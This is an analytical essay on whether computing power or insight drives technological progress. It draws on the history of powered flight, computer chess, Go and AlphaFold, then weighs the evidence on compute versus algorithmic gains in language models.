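| Engine | Horsepower | Weight in pounds | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam plant for Langley's models, 1894 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
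| Manly's engine for Langley's Aerodrome A, 1903 | 52 | about 125 | 2.4 |
| Wright engine, 1903, apparently without liquids | 11 | 140 | 12.7 |
| Wright engine, 1903, with water and oil | 12 | 180 | 15 |

Manly's engine produced five or six times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. Langley's aircraft as a whole also had more power for its weight. It weighed 750 pounds with a pilot aboard, according to the Linda Hall Library, or about 14 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights expected their Flyer to weigh about 700 pounds, or 58 pounds per horsepower.

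Manly tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac in October and December 1903, and fell into the river both times. The Wrights flew on 17 December, less than two weeks after his second attempt.

Historians give different reasons for the failure. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* blames the launcher, which snagged the aircraft both times. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces text from the National Air and Space Museum, blames the design, because Langley simply scaled up the unpiloted models he had flown successfully in 1896, and their structure and controls didn't suit a full-sized aircraft. Monash University adds that he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses in the frame. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss later rebuilt the Aerodrome and couldn't keep it flying either, but his floats had added 320 pounds and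 the old engine was down to about 35 horsepower. The failure shows that a superb engine wasn't enough, but it doesn't prove that control was what the aircraft lacked.

The Wright brothers treated control as the basic problem of flight and the engine as secondary, according to Leonard Hobbs, a career aircraft-engine engineer (Hobbs, *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, 1971). They experimented with gliders, using gravity as a free and reliable source of power, and later tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that people already knew how to build light enough engines. He said several builders had made working motors that weighed nine pounds per horsepower, which is less per horsepower than the engine the brothers eventually flew.

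Knowing more about wings and control let the Wrights manage with a weaker engine. They calculated that the Flyer needed at least 8 horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, according to Mac's Motor City Garage. With as much power per pound of aircraft as Langley provided, the Flyer would have needed about 49 horsepower. At 15 pounds per horsepower, that engine would have weighed around 730 pounds, more than the whole aircraft. The power a flying machine needed therefore depended on what its designer knew, and McCarthy and Yudkowsky say the same of the compute an AI needs.

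### Who flew, and in which decade

Much of this is compatible with Kokotajlo's distinction between who invents a technology and the decade in which it arrives. The Wrights were bicycle makers with a small workshop and one employee. They began work on their engine shortly before Christmas 1902 and first ran it on 12 February 1903. They could build it in under two months because other people had spent decades improving engines. In 1850, skill at steering would not have got them off the ground under power. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 with a cruder aircraft, very little control and a 50-horsepower engine. If the Wrights had stayed with bicycles, someone else would probably have flown before 1910.

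But engines may have been good enough for some time before 1903. *The “Air-Runners”*, an account of Langley's models, puts his 1894 steam plant at 1.1 horsepower and 6.4 pounds, which is more than twice the power per pound of the Wrights' engine. In May 1896 one of the models flew 3,300 feet in about 90 seconds, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the same decade the inventor Hiram Maxim brought a large steam-powered flying machine as far as flight tests. These engines don't prove that piloted flight was possible in 1894, because a small steam plant that runs for a minute and a half is much easier to make than one that carries a person. But the delay between sufficient power and flight could have been anything from almost nothing to nine years, depending on which engines count as sufficient.

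An error of nine years would have been excellent for a forecaster in 1860, but that accuracy is much less useful to people deciding between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2040.

### Brooks's Moon

Rodney Brooks draws the opposite lesson from the same history. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares AI research in the decades after 1956 to work on balloons, kites and gliders. In the analogy, deep learning then solved the power-to-weight problem, and AI became like the aeroplane of the early twentieth century, which was dangerous and primitive but about to transform war, trade and travel. Brooks places human-level intelligence on the Moon. No improvement to the aeroplane will ever get it there, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles.

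Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. On a planet of fixed density, gravity at the surface grows in proportion to the diameter. A planet twice as wide as the Earth would probably defeat today's chemical rockets, he thinks, and one four times as wide might defeat them permanently. The rocket equation shows why:

starting mass / final mass = e^(v / u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching a low orbit around the Earth takes about 7.9 kilometres a second, and a good chemical rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4 kilometres a second. Ignoring air resistance, the rocket must start at about 7 times its final mass. On a planet twice as wide, the required speed doubles and the ratio rises to about 52. On a planet four times as wide, the ratio is about 2,700. A forecaster who knew how rockets work but not the size of the planet could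 not estimate how much fuel was needed.

The analogy vividly describes an unknown threshold, but it provides no evidence that human-level AI is more like the Moon than the far side of the Atlantic. Brooks acknowledges that he began with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. One of his readers objected that nothing useful lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful abilities lie between today's AI and a human mind. Progress since then has fit the reader's view better, with language models gaining one valuable skill after another.

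### Computing power in five fields

Computing has left much better records than early aviation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. For each field they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

so that b is the improvement that goes with ten times as much power. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for. If it accounts for 88%, the remaining 12% comes from everything that doesn't move with computing power.

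| Field and measure | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in power | Variation explained | Yearly growth in power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% | 38% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, error in temperature three days ahead | 22 | −0.33°F | 94% | 51% |
| Oil, BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |
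| Protein folding, similarity to the real structure out of 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% | 145% |

An Elo rating measures a player's strength from the results of games. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take just under 76% of the game points. By the same formula, a player rated 242 points higher should take about 80%.

Steady improvement in these fields required exponential growth in computing power. The computing power used by chess programs grew 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 rating points per order of magnitude, that growth would add 34 points a year, and the programs gained 37.6. In weather forecasting, the error three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Cutting the error by one more degree would take about a thousand times as much computing power, which would take 17 years to reach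 at the past rate of growth. If chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of each extra step will rise tenfold, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

The percentages don't measure the effect of hardware alone, so these results support the raw-power view less strongly than they appear to. Thompson and colleagues state that their measure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. If programmers rewrite their software for a faster computer, the whole improvement counts towards computing power.

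In Go, a new idea made it worthwhile to use much more computing power, yet in a graph of performance against computing power, the improvement appears to come from the power. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it. Two years later, the developers of the program MoGo ran the method on supercomputers, and the cost of the machines used for Go peaked.

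As evidence that computing power causes improvement and doesn't merely rise alongside it, Thompson and colleagues point out that people in these fields have tested the effect directly. For example, before asking for money for a faster machine, the American weather agency NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether doubling the power would improve the forecast. Companies and governments have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such computers, which they probably wouldn't have done if the extra power made no difference. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but weaker evidence for the exact shares of improvement attributed to it.

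The oil result is the least convincing. Thompson and colleagues started with four companies but kept only BP, dropping two for lack of data and one because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. They estimate that this should have raised its success rate by some 228 percentage points, while the disappearance of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year, or 294 over the period. Because these two large effects offset each other, a small change in either can alter the estimate greatly.

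Individual chess programs typically fall 180 rating points from the trend line. That is equivalent to about 0.74 orders of magnitude of computing power, or roughly five years of growth at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. In Go the typical distance is 396 points, or five to six years of growth. So someone who knew exactly what rating was needed, and could fit the line to the whole history, would still typically have been wrong by about five years. A real forecaster would have had only the earlier part of the history and would probably have done worse.

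### Running new chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run programs from one period on computers from another. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate them. Running a new program on old hardware shows how much software has improved at playing on the hardware of that time, while the result of running an old program on new hardware also reflects how poorly the old software adapts to more power.

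Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, would have played on older computers. He ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower versions of itself and several older programs, limiting the number of positions it could examine. He then worked out which old computers could have examined that many positions in a tournament game. Stockfish 8 still matched Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS.

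Moravec estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, with its 480 special chess chips, ran at 3 million MIPS, which would be about 44,000 times the computing power that Stockfish needed. The gap is so large because Deep Blue relied unusually heavily on brute force. Hippke estimated that software had improved by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over ordinary programs of the time. A follow-up using his data found that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power used by the winner, Fritz.

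So the computers of 1994 were powerful enough for world-class chess and lacked only the program, which is what McCarthy had claimed about AI in general, though Hippke gave the program more memory than many old machines had. But programmers in 1994 could hardly have written Stockfish 8, even with unlimited talent. Regan explains that developers of recent programs use massive testing to set the weight of each feature of a position, such as the safety of the king. They needed fast computers to create a program that runs well on slow ones, much as researchers needed modern hardware to train AlexNet.

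In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reversed the earlier experiment. He first tried Rebel, a program from the 1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't tell how much stronger it was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. Over the same eight years, affordable processors had become only 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Giving the old version that extra speed closed 30 to 50% of the gap, depending on which ratings he used, so better software accounted for the other 50 to 70%. He tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less per player.

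Much of the difference between this result and the 88% that Thompson and colleagues attribute to computing power comes from what each study measured. Hippke ran the same program at different speeds, while Thompson's team compared different programs, each written for the computers of its time.

A fixed chess program gains less from each further doubling of speed. When Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013, examined 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, it gained 303 rating points. Going from 2 million to 4 million gained it only 79. Yet across six decades of chess programs, each tenfold increase in computing power came with roughly the same rating gain. The gains stayed steady because programmers wrote new software that could make use of the faster machines.

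Whether hardware or software matters more therefore depends on the standard of play. The follow-up with Fritz found that modern hardware would have made its 1995 performance more than a thousand times cheaper, while modern software would have made it 50 times cheaper, so hardware mattered more at that level. Software matters more at the level of today's best programs, because the old programs barely improve however much computing power they have.

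Chess may also be unusually easy to forecast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that researchers study chess because it has a long record of slow, consistent improvement. In other fields, one paper may reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, and graphs of progress in those fields aren't neat.

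### AlphaFold

Progress did jump in protein folding. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it determines what the protein does. Trying every possible shape is hopeless, since a protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ of them.

In 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to tackle protein folding with raw computing power. The company planned to build Blue Gene, a computer capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and use it to simulate the physical process of folding. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but biologists still had no general way to predict the shapes of proteins.

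DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020 without simulating the folding. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. When two units touch in the folded protein, mutations in one often accompany mutations in the other, so comparing the relatives gives clues about which units lie close together. A neural network combines these clues into estimates of how the units are arranged and converts them into a three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

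Every two years, researchers compete in a contest called CASP to predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold had a typical score of just under 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, a gain of about 27 points. According to Thompson and colleagues, computing power in the field was growing between 2.5- and 4-fold a year. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, two years of that growth should have added only 5 to 8 points.

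Thompson and colleagues nevertheless attribute 87% of the variation in protein folding performance to computing power. They went through about 200 papers but could find or estimate the computation used by only five programs, two of which were versions of AlphaFold. For the first AlphaFold, they had to guess by multiplying another program's figure by four. With so few cases, and with the best method also using a great deal of computing power, no statistical technique could separate the effect of the method from that of computing power. They recognised that the sample was small and, in a second analysis, also found that computing power mattered, but that analysis can't explain a jump of this size.

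A shortage of computing power doesn't explain why AlphaFold 2 came in 2020 either. The largest computation in the data took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar the year before. A 2008 supercomputer could in principle have done it in about 140 days. But in 2008 nobody had the right kind of network, and laboratories had published only about a third as many protein structures as they had by 2020.

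AlphaFold fits neither view well. DeepMind's researchers needed a new method, which favours the insight view, but they could build it only because modern hardware had made large neural networks practical. They also needed a stock of known protein structures, which neither computing power nor insight could have produced quickly. A forecaster who tracked the number of known structures might have done better than one who tracked computing power, but only by also guessing that a neural network could learn from them.

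### When power predicted the date

Of these technologies, computer chess came closest to being forecast from power. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, later recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a machine that looked 12 or 13 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, would compete for the world title. Belle looked 8 moves ahead. In the 1990s the Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, and used this to plan the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov. When Deep Blue beat him, it typically searched about 12 moves ahead.

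They could do this because chess programs already worked, and experiments had shown how much they improved with speed. The experiments measured that improvement in Elo points, and Kasparov had an Elo rating too, so the target was on the same scale. Good ideas also contributed, but Moravec counted only a handful, alongside a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions examined.

Even then, the date depended on spending. Looking each extra move ahead took about 5.5 times as much computation, so going from 8 moves to 12 or 13 took between 900 and 5,000 times as much. At growth of 38% a year, that increase would have taken 21 to 26 years and put a world-class chess machine in the 2000s. IBM reached that level in 1997 because it was willing to build a special supercomputer.

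Go had ratings as well, but for a long time no method could turn more computing power into championship play. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, though they warn that this could be much too low. Someone who knew that figure in 1997 and extrapolated Nordhaus's growth rate of 55% a year would have predicted a win in about 2017. But the figure applied only to AlphaGo's method, which nobody had invented in 1997. KataGo, a modern Go program, barely searches ahead and runs on a single processor core, yet it reaches a strong amateur level that older programs couldn't reach on large clusters of computers.

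The Wrights could calculate that they needed 8 horsepower only after they understood wings and control. Before that, people could make a reasonable guess at the required power from birds, good enough to predict roughly the right decade for powered flight. IBM's planners had a precise computing target for protein folding and hit it, but the target was for a method that didn't solve the problem.

Power has thus been most useful for predicting dates when a working method already improved reliably with more of it, people knew what level of performance they were aiming for, and someone was prepared to pay. Forecasters of transformative AI have working systems, good measurements of how those systems improve with compute, and companies with enormous budgets, but they have no target level of performance like the one Kasparov's rating gave computer chess.

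## How much of AI's progress came from computing power

Researchers can estimate how much compute a model took to train, but they can't observe the quality of its algorithms. They therefore measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left after subtracting compute's effect. Economists measure technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The method is sensible, but it makes every estimate of algorithmic progress depend on an estimate of compute's effect.

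### Subtracting the effect of compute

Suppose that ten times as much compute, used with the same methods, adds 10 points to a model's score on some test. A year later, the best model uses four times as much compute (0.60 orders of magnitude) and scores 10.8 points higher. The extra compute accounts for 6 of those points. Gaining the other 4.8 from compute would have taken a further threefold increase (0.48 orders of magnitude), so better algorithms were worth as much as tripling the compute. The worked example uses these two growth rates, fourfold a year for compute and threefold a year for algorithms.

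If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 points, the same 10.8 points correspond to 1.35 orders of magnitude of compute. Compute supplied 0.60 of that, leaving 0.75 for algorithms, or a factor of 5.6. If a tenfold increase adds 12 points, algorithms contributed only 0.30, or a factor of 2. So a 20% error in the effect of compute changes the estimate for algorithms from a factor of 3 to either 5.6 or 2.

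The usual starting point is a 2024 study of 231 language models by Anson Ho's team at Epoch AI. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and release date, and treated the improvement associated with release date as algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report that this progress amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period. By this measure, compute supplied about 62% of the progress and algorithms 38%.

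### When better methods go with bigger runs

The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is false, and that it matters if developers with better algorithms choose larger or smaller training runs than their rivals. Whitfill used a simplified version of the curve, in which only data and time affect the error:

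ln(error) = constant − β × ln(data) − γ × years

Here β is the benefit of more data and γ is the yearly benefit of better methods. The rate of algorithmic progress is γ / β, the yearly increase in data that would give the same benefit as better methods.

If the companies with the most data also have the best engineers, some of what the engineers achieved will look like an effect of data, making the estimate of β too high and that of algorithmic progress too low. But a company with much better methods may lead with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more, which would make the estimate of β too low and that of progress too high. Whitfill couldn't tell which effect is stronger.

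To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and added made-up differences in the quality of algorithms. True progress in this simulation was 45% a year. The method estimated only 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to go with less. The exact figures depend on how much the made-up algorithms vary in quality, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

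One comparison hints that this bias made the 2024 study overstate the growth rate. Experiments that vary the data and keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the study's fit gave about 0.04. If the bias caused the whole difference, the study overstated the rate about ninefold, and a threefold yearly gain would be only about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two β values could differ for many other reasons. The 13% figure also looks too low, because it compounds to less than fourfold over 11 years, and Gundlach's team directly measured about twice that total, even in tiny models.

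In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then measured the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. Using the average of the three, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year.

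The estimates behind that average vary widely. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, because extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. They had only four models from each family, and their estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain a year. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they didn't have enough data to check.

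### Rebuilding the gains in small models

Gundlach's team checked the 22,000-fold figure by experiment. They trained small language models with and without various improvements from the period, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The ratio between the two amounts is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match its benefit. The ImageNet study behind Cotra's figure used the same principle, but Gundlach's team applied it to one improvement at a time.

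Most of the individual changes, such as better ways to represent a word's position or to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains together gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with the old design, because the gains overlapped. Estimates from other studies add about a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

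*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar result from a team at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that help at any scale made a 165-million-parameter model about 3.5 times as efficient. One of the three, FlashAttention, mainly saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with Gundlach's.

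The missing factor could mean that the 2024 study was wrong, but Gundlach's team suspected that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in the small ones they could afford. They tested this on the biggest change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly.

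Researchers trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes more compute with either design, it needed 29 times as much. The gap seemed to widen steadily as the models grew. By contrast, the gap between a modern transformer and one that lacked four of the improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

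### How a gain can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain from a method like the transformer is scale-dependent, meaning it grows with the amount of compute used. This happens when the new method has a larger exponent in its scaling law than the old one. Suppose the part of the error above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.08 with an old method and C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is compute, and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. These exponents are made up, though Gundlach's team measured 0.093 for their transformers.

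Scaling the old method up by seven orders of magnitude, to 10²² FLOP, lowers its error by 7 × 0.08 = 0.56 orders of magnitude. The new method achieves the same reduction with an increase of only 0.56 / 0.10 = 5.6 orders of magnitude, so it needs 1.4 orders of magnitude less compute, a factor of 25.

| Compute with the old method | Compute the new method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
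| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| 10²² | 4 × 10²⁰ | 25 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 100 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, this gain grows by a factor of 1.3 a year even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. A researcher who subtracts the effect of compute in the usual way will count that growth as continuing algorithmic progress.

Developers also changed how they divided their compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI's first scaling laws suggested that as budgets grew, models should grow much faster than their datasets. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute and four times as much data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The two approaches give nearly the same results at the small scale of OpenAI's experiments, but the older one wastes more and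 more compute as models grow.

Gundlach's team extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added up the gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | ×352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | ×3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | ×2.6 | 12% |
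| All together | ×3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times the reconstruction's 3,360-fold gain, a gap that better data and untested improvements might explain. Spread evenly over 11 years, the gains are 2.5-fold and 2.1-fold a year, so the two results are much closer than they look. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total gain over the same period might be only about twentyfold.

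The share of progress that came from compute depends on how we credit algorithms that need large computers. If physical compute grew by 7 orders of magnitude and algorithms added 3.5, compute supplied two thirds of the total. But about 3.1 of those 3.5 came from methods that would have been far less useful without large computers, and crediting those gains to compute raises its share to 96%. Both figures are valid, because developers needed both the transformer and the hardware, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

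The yearly rate of progress also depends on which old method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach's team imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero.

### Extrapolating from tiny models

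The main weakness of this reconstruction is that its models were small. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. According to Epoch AI, all the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 352-fold gain therefore depends on extrapolating a curve by more than five orders of magnitude.

Extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the estimated gain. In the made-up example, the new method was 25 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. If the old method's exponent were 0.085 instead of 0.080, the gain would be only 11-fold, and if it were 0.075, the gain would be 56-fold. Gundlach's team varied the difference between their exponents by 25% and found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the broad conclusion is more reliable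 than the figure of 3,360. But this test doesn't account for the possibility that the curves bend beyond the range of the experiments.

The switch to Chinchilla's recipe shows that measured exponents can be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers misjudged theirs partly because they worked with small models. Some of the measured gap between transformers and LSTMs may also reflect practice, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and nobody has made a comparable effort with LSTMs. Better settings could narrow that gap, as they did in a comparison of two training procedures. People long thought that SGD, a simple procedure, was much worse for transformers than Adam, the standard one, but a later study found that the difference is very small with the right settings.

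Even if the extrapolation is right, the pattern may say more about what researchers were looking for than about what is possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large training runs and that the usual formula, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, is therefore wrong. They offer an extreme alternative:

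capability = min(A, T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 increases capability a hundredfold. In a world like this, progress would soon stop if compute stopped growing.

Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has little reason to look for the best way to use a small, fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have that reason and might find improvements nobody has bothered to look for. University laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some of this work.

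Cunningham and colleagues give a figure that supports this reply. Since 2019, better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of error by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is much faster than the 1.5-fold a year they take from Gundlach's work for small-scale training. Training time can fall without a matching drop in the number of operations, since programmers can also make better use of a chip. Still, GPT-2 is a small model by today's standards, and progress on it has been fast because many people have competed to train it quickly.

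### Comparing 809 models

Experiments on small models can't show what separates the best models from the rest. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and divided the differences into the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, each company's own techniques, and factors specific to a single model.

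The analysis used the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score / (100 − score)), because each extra point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Ten times as much compute increased the log-odds by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Adjusted for guessing, the best model's score rose from 30% in their first period (Llama 2 70B) to 85% in their last (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The increase in compute, about 5,000-fold by their figures, should have added 2.9 by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and company techniques added 0.3. Differences between the two models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

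This strongly supports the importance of compute, but the exact percentage is doubtful. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their proprietary models, so Mertens's team used a website's estimates for many of them. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute would have added 2.2 instead of 2.9. When the team left out the models with these estimates, compute was still the largest factor.

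The effect of compute also depends on which models are included. Among the major developers' larger models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase would explain about two thirds of the improvement at the frontier.

Shared algorithmic progress is even harder to estimate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching the performance of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. Their coefficients place all of this gain by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and none afterwards. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.2 for the major developers' models but 51 for the larger half of those models, because extra compute seems to help the larger models less. As at the start of this section, a lower estimate of compute's contribution automatically means a higher one for algorithms.

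They also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though compute was still the largest factor. The omission matters because GPT-4.5 wasn't really the best model of its time. On the scale that Ho, Denain and their colleagues built, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, although o1 came out first. The 80 to 90% figure therefore applies to the last generation of ordinary language models, and the share is probably lower for the models that replaced them.

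Compute mattered less away from the frontier. It explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even within a single company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The gap was 186-fold on a mathematics test. Some companies specialise in efficient small models, and developers also tune particular models for particular subjects.

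### Better data and hidden compute

The improvement that compute doesn't explain also includes better training data, so *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. Developers once trained on more or less raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, write much of it with other models, and pay specialist companies over a billion dollars a year for more. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model from 2024, with the improvements in open datasets over a similar period. Their post, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attributes most of the progress to data but calls it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

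Better data could explain why estimates of efficiency gains in recent years are so high. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now thinks most likely, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho also points out that AI improved in the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can.

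The uncertainty has grown as researchers have collected more evidence. After updating the data in the 2024 study, Epoch AI widened its 95% interval from 1.8–5.3× a year to 1.5–64× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates that agree much more closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on the falling price of running models, so the agreement may be partly luck.

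Some gains that seem to come from better data actually come from uncounted compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with only 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it depended on the compute Google had already used to train BERT. The same applies when a large model writes the training text for a small one.

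This affects several of the highest estimates. MIRI's estimate of a 60-fold yearly gain is based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Those will often be small models that learned from large ones. In data from Mertens's team, the compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold. The last model in that decline, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model that also served as its teacher.

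### Developers with less hardware

Companies that can't buy enough chips offer a rough test of how far algorithms can replace compute. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had used 30.8 million hours, on somewhat better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the Llama model and was at least as capable.

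An elevenfold reduction in computing power in five months is far more than would be expected from the usual estimates of progress. A rate of threefold a year gives a factor of 1.6 in that time, and tenfold a year gives 2.6. But with a 41-fold spread between models from the same company, an elevenfold difference between two models from different companies isn't surprising. Meta had chosen a simple design that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion.

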